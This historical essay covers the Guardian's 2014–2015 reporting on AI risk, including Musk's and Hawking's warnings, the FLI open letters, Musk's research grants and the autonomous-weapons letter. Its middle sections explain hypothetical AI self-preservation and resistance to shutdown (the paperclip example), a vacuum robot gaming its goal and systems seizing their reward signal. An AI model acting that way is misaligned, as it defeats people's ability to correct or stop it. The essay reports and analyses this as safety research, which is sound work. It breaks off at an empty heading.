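# The Guardian and AI risk in 2015: open letters, Musk's grants and Hawking

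## What The Guardian was saying about AI before 2015

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper whose website, in 2014 and 2015, also carried articles from The Observer, then its Sunday sister paper. In 2015 it reported several events that made AI risk (the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, from accidents and weapons to human extinction) a regular news story. An open letter in January called for research on safe AI, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. In July a second letter opposed autonomous weapons, in October the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from the public about AI, and in December Musk and others founded OpenAI. The arguments behind these events were older, and the press had widely reported Musk and Hawking making them in 2014. *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, Sean Jones's 2015 master's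 thesis at the University of Alberta, lists 68 articles mentioning artificial intelligence that The Guardian's website ran in 2014, which gives a fairly good record of what its readers had seen by then.

### The worry about superintelligence

The most serious harm under discussion was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Its usual source in these discussions was superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody had built such a system in 2014, but the idea was about fifty years old. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and the process could continue without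 human help. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In the passage, reprinted in *Ultraintelligent Machines*, he wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The fear is of a very capable AI system whose goals are not aligned, which is researchers' term for matching what people want of it. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on this problem, explained it for general readers in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He took the core of the case from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook. First, the goals people give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Second, a sufficiently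 capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, whatever its goal, because both help it finish the job. The stock example is a system told to make paperclips. It can make more of them if it stays switched on and controls more metal, energy and money, so it has a reason to resist people who might stop it and to take what they need to live. It could do this without hating anyone or "waking up".

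Muehlhauser wrote that the two points did not by themselves establish a serious threat, since the technical problem might turn out easier than it looked, or governments might deal with it as they had dealt with ozone-damaging chemicals. His case did not depend on such machines coming soon. He expected them later than most AI scientists did, but wanted work to start anyway because he thought it would take several decades. He also cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs at some point in the century. On average, they gave a 40% probability that the outcome would be "on balance good" and an 8% probability of existential catastrophe. That 8% is high for an outcome so severe, and the survey could support either an optimistic or an alarming headline. Muehlhauser warned against relying on the scientists' dates, because people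 who build AI systems are not experts in long-range forecasting.

### How it reached the news in 2014

On 27 January 2014, The Guardian published "Google buys UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m", a story about a London company few readers had probably heard of. In June the paper connected the purchase with human extinction, though the two were not necessarily related, in a story headlined "Elon Musk says he invested in DeepMind over 'Terminator' fears". Musk, who ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had been an early investor.

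In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* with Oxford University Press, and it became the standard text on the dangers of AI. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarised it as a book about the future of AI and the risks to human civilisation. On a Guardian podcast that summer, Bostrom separated the problem of making a superintelligent machine from the problem of controlling it, and said that a great many people were working on the first and hardly anyone on the second. In August Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Newspapers were still repeating the line in the autumn, including the newspaper that was the source for the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*.

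Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was answering an audience question about AI. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives his answer. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, to make sure "that we don't do something very foolish". He compared AI researchers to the man in the stories who summons a demon, sure that he can control it with his pentagram and holy water.

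The Guardian's headline on 27 October, "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat", left out Musk's "guess" and "probably". The same day Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote in Time that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms", an odd description given those two words. Many headlines mentioned the demon, but few mentioned regulation, the only thing Musk had actually proposed.

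Hawking, too, was answering a question about something else when he warned about AI on 2 December. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, which Intel had just rebuilt with software that learned to predict his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that when asked about this system, a basic form of AI, Hawking said: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said existing AI had been very useful, but he feared a machine that matched or surpassed people. As in Good's intelligence explosion, it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while slow biological evolution held humans back. The quoted remarks do not explain why such a machine would harm anybody, but Hawking gave a reason in October 2015. The BBC also asked Rollo Carpenter, who had made the chatbot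 Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades, thought that people would stay in charge of it "for a decently long time", and admitted that nobody could know whether it would help, ignore or destroy them.

Hawking had already warned about AI in May, in an article he wrote with several other scientists for The Independent, according to that paper's *Stephen Hawking*. His December warning was shorter and went much further.

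### The Guardian's coverage in Jones's study

Jones studied how newspapers framed AI, meaning which parts of the subject they stressed and which they left out. He chose the newspaper with the largest online readership, as far as he could establish, in each of four countries: The Guardian, The New York Times, The Sydney Morning Herald and The Toronto Star. He searched their websites for 2014 articles containing the exact term "artificial intelligence", then read the results in three rounds, discarding the irrelevant ones and setting aside those that argued at length about what AI might do. He did all the reading and sorting himself.

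The search produced 340 articles, 68 of them from The Guardian. Of those 68, Jones classed 34 as rich in argument, 16 as relevant but thin, 17 as not relevant and one as unsuitable. The proportion rich in argument was much higher than at The New York Times, where it was 28 out of 130 and many of the hits were film reviews and company results.

Jones most often found AI framed as competition, with AI as a weapon or an opponent: armies against armies, China against the West, machines against workers, technology companies against everyone else. His Guardian examples include "Google's robot army in action", from February, and Andrew Martin's August article about the Cambridge centre. The headline of Martin's article called the centre's founders a "scientific A-Team" and listed "rogue AI and the paperclip apocalypse" among the dangers they were fighting. Readers who didn't know the paperclip thought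 experiment would have learned little about that danger from the headline.

Jones used the frame of nature for articles about whether something artificial can take a human's place as a driver, nurse or lover. His examples come from the other three papers. At least two headlines on The Guardian's list seem to fit the frame, "Computer dating: coming soon to an operating system near you?" and "Will we ever have love affairs with video game characters?", though Jones does not say where he put them.

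The frame of artifice covers fiction, magic and religion, including Musk's demon. Under it, he quotes a contributor to The Guardian of 3 December, the day after Hawking's interview, who wanted research to "proceed serenely with the angels". The only Guardian article on his list for that day is "Why we must not stall technological progress, despite its threat to humanity". So people worried about AI were not the only ones using religious language.

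Jones writes that combative headlines almost always came with at least one reference to *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film about a war between people and self-aware machines. He had difficulty finding an article that mentioned no film in its text or picture, and he found no favourable mention of a fictional AI in the whole sample. These are impressions, however. He gives no count of *Terminator* references for The Guardian or any other paper, and only one of the 68 Guardian headlines names the film.

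The study has other weaknesses, some of which Jones acknowledges. It is exploratory, and another reader might have found different frames. He left out the search term "AI" because it would have returned too many results, so he will have missed articles that used only the abbreviation. He does not report how often each frame occurred in each paper, so it is impossible to tell whether The Guardian was more or less alarmist than the rest. His table has 34 argument-rich Guardian articles, but his list marks 33. More seriously, he concludes that the coverage shut down debate and pushed readers towards an anti-technology view, although he did not study any readers.

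The headlines are in some ways more informative than the frames. Only about a third of the 33 marked Guardian articles have headlines about machines outgrowing or endangering humanity. The rest concern jobs, facial recognition, storytelling software, robot actors and similar topics. Judging by the number of articles, the year's biggest AI story was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy. Its promoters said it had passed the Turing test by persuading judges that it was human. Nine headlines between 9 and 13 June name the test or the chatbot. One includes the question "And are we all doomed now?", and another calls the claim nonsense.

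### The sceptics

The paper ran other dissenting headlines too. In January it had published "Forget artificial intelligence. It's artificial idiocy we need to worry about", and in June "Don't believe the science hype – we haven't created true AI yet". On 10 December, eight days after Hawking's interview, it ran "Google's Eric Schmidt says AI concerns are normal but 'misguided'".

Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, supports the sceptics less than he seems to. His full phrase was "to some degree misguided", and ITPro's *Google chairman blasts "misguided" AI concerns* shows that he was talking largely about jobs. He told a conference in New York that people had always feared machines would take their work, and cited the loom as an example of mechanisation that had brought benefits. City AM's *Google's Eric Schmidt says artificial intelligence concerns are normal but misguided* nevertheless presented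 the remark as a reply to Hawking and Musk, with a dig at Google's own investment in AI. The remark does not answer either of them, because a loom cannot design a better loom.

The roboticist Alan Winfield had made a much better argument in The Observer on 10 August, under the headline "Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster". *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) reproduces the text he submitted, which may differ a little from the printed one. He wrote that superintelligence would endanger humanity only if a whole series of things happened: people built an AI equal to a human, the AI came to understand fully how it works, it then succeeded in improving itself, it started to consume resources, by accident or from malice, and people failed to pull the plug. Winfield called the result "not impossible" but "improbable", and thought that dwelling on it drew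 attention away from climate change and bioterrorism.

Winfield's conclusion depends on the probabilities of the steps, but he gave none. Five steps with a 50% chance each have a combined probability of about 3%, while five at 90% each come to 59%. He did raise real objections to some steps in Good's argument. He argued that a machine as clever as an ordinary person could not redesign itself, since it would need everything its design team knew and some insight the team had missed. Each gain in intelligence would also probably be harder to achieve than the last, slowing any explosion. He was less cautious about the first step, human-level AI, which he put about as far from the AI of 2014 as faster-than-light travel is from present spaceflight, or further. That comparison looks much worse now than it did then. Toby Walsh, another AI researcher who thought the danger some way off, was more modest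 about timing. He wrote in The Conversation in January 2015 that for the last 30 or 40 years his colleagues had been predicting human-level machines in 30 or 40 years.

The Guardian's AI topic page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014), still had Winfield's article as its top story in September, above Martin's article on the Cambridge centre. The article was less combative than its headline suggested. Winfield had heard Bostrom's podcast and agreed "100%" that too few people worked on control. He said he was one of the few, and he wanted robotics and AI research to go through ethical approval, as research on human subjects does. He disagreed with Muehlhauser about what to work on first. Winfield wanted to make the simple robots of the near future safe and ethical, while Muehlhauser thought that the distant problem would need decades of work and so could not wait.

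The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-area non-profit then run by volunteers, wanted research on both. It published the two 2015 letters and gave out Musk's money. One of its founders was the MIT professor Max Tegmark. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* grouped him with Musk and Hawking among those worried about AI.

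## January: the open letter and Musk's $10 million

The January letter and Musk's donation both came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for it. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and the three founders of DeepMind on the organising committee.

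The programme had long sessions on the economy, on how and when somebody might build human-level AI, on the intelligence explosion, and on law and ethics. Musk and Bostrom spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Google's general counsel sat on the law panel, which discussed who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. In the afternoons people talked in small groups on the beach.

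FLI admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat what a speaker had said without that speaker's permission. So reporters had to rely largely on what the organisers published afterwards: an open letter, a longer document on research priorities and, a few days later, the news of Musk's $10 million.

### The letter

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) carried the letter's text on 11 January, when just over 70 people had signed it. The letter is mild and only four paragraphs long. The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effect on society would probably grow, and that the possible benefits were huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does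 not mention superintelligence or use the words "risk" or "danger". The nearest it comes to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls".

Some of the organisers in Cambridge explained the timing in an article for CRASSH, a humanities and social science research centre at the university. They said new methods such as deep learning had suddenly sped up work on problems like image and speech recognition, so effects on society that had seemed remote now looked pressing. They thought human-level AI was still decades away, "or possibly even centuries", and wanted to use the time. The upper end of that range now looks unlikely, but it shows that the case for the letter depended little on a machine takeover being close.

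The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include much of the leadership of AI research at the time. Russell and Peter Norvig of Google, co-authors of the standard AI textbook, both signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, and DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Other signatories included Hawking and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Musk was the 37th to sign, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year.

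Signing the letter committed people to little. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who thought superintelligence might end humanity, could sign it, and so could Toby Walsh, who thought the danger was some way off. The letter is good evidence that leading AI researchers wanted work on safety, but not that they shared Musk's view that developing AI was like summoning a demon.

### The research priorities document

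The substance of the open letter was in its attachment, a version of which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published in the AAAI's magazine that winter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities.

The document's short-term section begins with economics. It asks which jobs machines will take over and in what order, what will happen to the wages of the people who did them, and whether a basic income would help. It notes that unemployment is not the same as leisure, and calls for research on policies that might break the link between being out of work and being unhappy. On law, it says that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". It also asks whether autonomous weapons could comply with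 humanitarian law, whether a ban on them would be enforceable, and what meaningful human control over a weapon would mean.

The computer science comes under four headings:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?"). Programmers had already done this for a small operating-system kernel called seL4. It is harder for a robot, because its designers only partly know the world it will operate in, and harder again for a system that learns.
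- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not do something unwanted anyway ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

Validity is the least obvious of these and probably the most important for what came later. A proof about a program shows only that its behaviour will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Even a flawless proof is no help if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements poorly describe what people wanted. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, the best way to follow the instruction is to repeatedly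 dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, since nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most mental work. The vacuum cleaner's problem becomes serious here, because a very capable system that learns from rewards may find ways to take control of the reward signal. Muehlhauser had described the problem of a system that avoids being switched off. To address it, Russell and colleagues proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction. They also wanted work on machines that learn what people value by watching how they behave, since writing down all human preferences looked hopeless. A self-improving machine ought to check that its redesigned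 successor is safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving, in any straightforward way, that a similar system is reliable.

Russell and colleagues discussed the intelligence explosion last, and very cautiously. They quoted a 2008–09 AAAI panel whose members were sceptical about it overall but still thought more research would be worthwhile.

They argued that the chance of very capable AI "need not be high, merely nonnegligible" to justify spending money on this research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They cited Ernest Rutherford as a warning against confident dismissal, because he called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is weaker than it looks, because an insurance policy pays out if the house burns down, while research on a problem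 decades ahead may turn out to be useless. Rutherford is also a selective example, because AI researchers had a long record of expecting progress too soon. But the sums under discussion were small, so justifying them did not take a strong argument.

### The Guardian's two reports

Alex Hern, a technology journalist at The Guardian, reported the letter on 12 January. His article named Musk in its headline and carried a *Terminator* picture. The letter is nothing like Musk's speech about summoning the demon, though anyone who saw only the headline and picture would have expected something similar.

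The article was better than its presentation, which reporters often don't control. Hern gave a fair account of the short-term priorities, which are the least dramatic part of the story and the easiest to leave out. His one real mistake was quoting the attached document as if it were the letter. This matters a little because the signatories had put their names to four paragraphs about making AI useful, while the document goes much further, with questions about killer robots and machines that resist being switched off. But the letter recommends the document as a source of examples, so Hern was not attributing to the signatories anything they had disowned.

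Three days later FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduces his statement, in which he deferred to the scientists: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore putting up the money. This was modest, since he had been warning about AI in public for months before any of them signed.

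Hern also covered the donation, and called most of the research priorities "prosaic". The word was useful for readers who had heard AI likened to a demon the previous autumn. It is accurate by number of topics, since more of them concern lawsuits, wages, privacy and software bugs than runaway machines, but less accurate by length, because the long-term priorities take up nearly half of the published version.

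The organisations involved also made Musk the story, so it would be unfair to blame the newspaper for doing so. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) has his name in the title, although the text is about how the money would be divided, with most going to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy. When the grants came through in July, Oxford's press office began its headline with his name.

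### Where the money went

In 2015, FLI invited applications for a first round of about $6 million of Musk's $10 million, which it had to spread over three years at $2 million a year. Google had reportedly paid many times that for DeepMind.

About 300 groups applied, asking for $105 million in total. Open Philanthropy, an American funder that had just made AI one of its priorities, looked through the applications and concluded that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel.

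On 1 July, Kumar (2015) announced the 37 winners for FLI in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. They shared about $7 million. *Terminator Genisys* opened in cinemas the same week, and Tegmark used the occasion to say that the problem with the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues, not that it would happen.

By far the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre run jointly by the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford, and CSER in Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the sum as £1 million and promises the world's largest group working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

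Most of the other grants were between $50,000 and $250,000. Dietterich received $200,000 to study how a learning system can detect that it has encountered something unlike anything in its training and is about to fail. He explained that early AI dealt with worlds where everything was known, and later AI dealt with uncertainties that its designers had listed in advance. He wanted systems that would behave cautiously when they encountered things their designers had not anticipated.

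Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study how people could supervise intelligent machines. Having a person approve every decision is safe but slow, and it becomes more expensive as the machine becomes more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* summarises his proposal, which was to have the machine do what its human operator would have done if consulted. The project addressed the risks that the machine would predict the operator wrongly and that, in some fields, the operator would not understand enough to give a sensible answer.

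FLI also funded two projects that took nearly opposite approaches. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $250,000 to build simple mathematical models of very capable systems, including one that would let its programmers correct its goals. Fallenstein's proposal compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the equations of rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could build the rocket. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650. In his proposal, he dismissed mathematical proofs about self-improving machines as dependent on unrealistic assumptions, and suggested letting a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and testing each against experience.

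Only two of the 37 project titles contain the word "superintelligence", which gives some support to Hern's use of the word "prosaic". But several other projects, including Christiano's and Steunebrink's, dealt with the subject under another name.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the grants at $7.1 million in its annual report, but those listed in the report add up to $6.7 million, and the total on its current programme page is $6.5 million. Much of this was to be paid in later years. FLI spent $2.9 million in total in 2015, of which 89%, or about $2.6 million, went on these grants. If $6.5 million is the final figure and includes all of Open Philanthropy's contribution, Musk's part of the first round was about $5.3 million, a little over half of the $10 million in the headlines. FLI said in July that it would put the remaining $4 million into whichever areas looked most promising.

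### What the grants achieved

The fullest assessment comes from Open Philanthropy, a year and a half after the projects began. Open Philanthropy was not a neutral judge, because it had paid for part of the programme, and Daniel Dewey, the staff member who did most of the judging, had helped to run the programme and had co-written the research priorities document. FLI also saw the text before publication. These ties make the lukewarm parts of the assessment more believable.

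By FLI's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He was less impressed by the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and had taken up AI risk early. These people would probably have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as safety research to get the money.

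Some of the weaknesses came from the competition's design. On the advice of its expert reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Many of the resulting three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network. In hindsight that was the worst gap, because deep learning is behind all of today's leading AI systems.

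The indirect effects may have been larger. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also had the impression that popular articles about AI risk had become more accurate and sympathetic, though it did not know how much the grants had contributed.

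### The argument about famous names

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos, who studies the social side of technology, traced how warnings between 2014 and 2018 established AI as an existential threat in public debate. Galanos argued that the scientists and entrepreneurs giving the warnings were undoubtedly experts in something, but that their knowledge of AI was questionable. The summary of a later Galanos lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, states more bluntly that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge" and influenced the debate on AI policy.

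Evidence supports the part about attention. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), a study of Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018, found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. The study attributed the change to public statements by prominent people, since no disaster had occurred. Musk likened AI to summoning a demon and Hawking gave his BBC interview in that quarter, so the change had begun before anyone signed the letter. In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, found that nearly 12% of British articles on AI mentioned Musk, though some of those articles may have been about Tesla's cars.

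Even FLI had complained that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Krakovna (2015) made the complaint in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* and directed readers to a survey of AI researchers' own views. Five weeks later, FLI's announcement of the grants named the same three men in its third sentence.

Galanos's point about expertise is harder to accept. Russell, Hinton, Bengio and the founders of DeepMind knew as much about AI as anyone alive, and they signed the letter. Russell co-wrote a document containing the arguments about machines resisting shutdown, and he had also been making the case in his own name. Programming may also not be the relevant skill. Judging whether a machine with badly chosen goals would be dangerous depends partly on understanding incentives, and judging how soon it might exist requires forecasting.

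Researchers could sign the January letter without sharing Musk's alarm. All three of DeepMind's founders signed it, and in 2015 the company told The Guardian that AI is a tool which humans can control. These positions are consistent, because the letter called for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want. But DeepMind was stating as fact what the research was supposed to bring about, and it had an obvious commercial interest in sounding reassuring. Still, its statement gave The Guardian's readers a view from inside AI research that was much calmer than Musk's. So the famous outsiders decided which version of the worry most people heard, but they did not invent the worry, although Galanos's account might suggest they did.

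FLI asked for much more than research in its later letters. In March 2023 it called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed that letter. The Guardian named Musk again in its 2023 headline, and in 2025 it put Prince Harry and Meghan ahead of the AI pioneers who also signed. Those pioneers included Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the 2015 letter, where the strongest warning was the word "pitfalls".

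## July: the letter against autonomous weapons

FLI's second letter of 2015 called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Representatives of 88 countries had already discussed such weapons in Geneva from 13 to 17 April, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to the Arms Control Association's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015), they widely agreed that controlling autonomous weapons was important, but could not agree on how.

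### The British position and The Guardian's editorial

A few states, including Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Holy See, wanted a ban. Only Israel and the United States wanted to keep the option of developing the weapons, according to *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems* (2015), an account of the meeting by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Britain had no intention of developing autonomous weapons but opposed prohibiting them.

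A Foreign Office spokesperson told The Guardian, in a statement that The Independent repeated, that international humanitarian law, the law of war, "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". That law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. On this view, a ban is unnecessary because using a weapon that cannot meet these requirements is already illegal.

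Acheson (2015), in *Rights and responsibilities of humanity*, reported several replies from the meeting. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that a commander may decide on moral grounds against an attack that the law allows, and that this option would probably disappear with an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch had found that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. This reply damaged the British argument most, because a law does not regulate much if nobody can be punished for breaking it.

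The Guardian disagreed with the government in an editorial that week, "The Guardian view on robots as weapons: the human factor". According to Calum Chace, a reader whose reply the paper printed, the editorial's reasoning was that a robot can never bear moral responsibility, so people must always keep control of robots that kill.

To justify a rule about human control, that argument must also show that nobody else could fairly take the blame for what the robot does. A landmine cannot be morally responsible either, but people can still blame the army that laid it. Human Rights Watch's finding about liability is some evidence that nobody else could take the blame for a robot. Chace objected instead to the word "never". He thought machines might become responsible if their abilities matched people's in every respect, and cited surveys in which about half of AI researchers thought this could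 happen before 2050. He also asked whether wars between robots would not be better than human slaughter.

### What the letter asked for

The July letter was Russell's idea (GBH, 2015). He and Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July in Buenos Aires, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed. The signatories included Musk, Hawking, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

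Like the January letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has only four paragraphs. It begins by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". It gives the example of an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that could search for people meeting certain pre-defined criteria and kill them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions", so it did not cover the drone strikes that the United States was then carrying out in Pakistan and Yemen.

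They then claimed that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible in practice, if not in law, "within years, not decades". This was a safer forecast than most in AI because it did not depend on a breakthrough. Walsh wrote in The Conversation in August that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was practically on the shelves of hardware stores.

The signatories' main argument was that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no expensive or hard-to-get raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap Soviet rifle used in wars all over the world. They would then reach the black market, and eventually terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought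 them ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also weakens the letter's case, since a weapon that is cheap and easy to build is hard to ban effectively. Walsh more or less admitted this in The Conversation when the letter came out. He wrote that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon, and that a ban would not stop terrorists. But he thought a ban would create enough stigma to make ordinary armies hold back, and that terrorists would have to develop the weapons themselves because they could not buy them. His model was the UN protocol on blinding lasers, which came into force in 1998. Doctors still use the same technology to correct eyesight, but no arms manufacturer sells it as a weapon.

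The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers did not want to build weapons, and did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so and provoke "a major public backlash against AI". They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported agreements that "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. The chemical ban had been less successful than this suggested. In August Walsh himself listed chemical weapons among the arms whose bans some countries had broken or never joined.

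The letter ends with a demand for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" narrows the ban by leaving out defensive systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. "Meaningful human control" is the standard that a person must really decide on each use of force, but its precise meaning has never been agreed. The signatories did not explain either term or settle the questions about enforcement and human control that the research priorities document had left open in January.

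### Gibbs's report

Samuel Gibbs reported the letter for The Guardian on 27 July, the day before the announcement, under the headline "Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons". Wired UK credited The Guardian with having the story first, but any lead was less than a day. FLI released the letter that Monday, according to Huddleston's *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists dozens of reports with the same date, including those in The New York Times, The Independent and the Daily Mail.

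The headline's "warfare AI" and the picture caption's "military AI development" describe a much wider ban than the signatories wanted. Taken literally, they would cover software that plans supply routes. The signatories had written that AI could make battlefields safer in many ways, especially for civilians. Russell later wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that some military uses of AI, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial.

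Gibbs also connected the letter to Musk's and Hawking's 2014 warnings about human extinction, which rest on a different argument. Musk and Hawking feared a machine far more capable than people that does not do what people want. The July signatories worried that fairly simple machines would do exactly what a warlord who owned them wanted, and aligning the machines' goals with their owner's would not prevent this.

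Wozniak signed the letter against autonomous weapons even though he no longer feared a robot takeover, which shows that the two worries are separate. He had recently warned about the dangers of AI, but by July he thought that people would be fine if robots took over, because they would become the robots' pets.

Gibbs was not the only one to make the connection. Walsh mentioned the warnings by Musk, Hawking and Wozniak in his own article about the letter, although in August he insisted that the letter did not discuss sentient weapons. Other outlets went much further than The Guardian. The radio station WBUR called its segment *Killer Robots Could Destroy Humanity (So Let's Stop That From Happening, OK?)* (2015). The Next Web's *Musk and Hawking lead 1,000 strong call for AI weapons ban* (2015) opened with Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and also quoted Hawking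 on the end of the human race. Computerworld's headline, "Leading A.I. researchers, scientists want a ban on autonomous weapons", was accurate and named no celebrities.

By late August, the campaign had counted 1,821 articles on the letter in about 40 languages. The real figure is lower, because the list includes articles about Hawking's question-and-answer session on Reddit, some of which came out before the letter.

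### The objections

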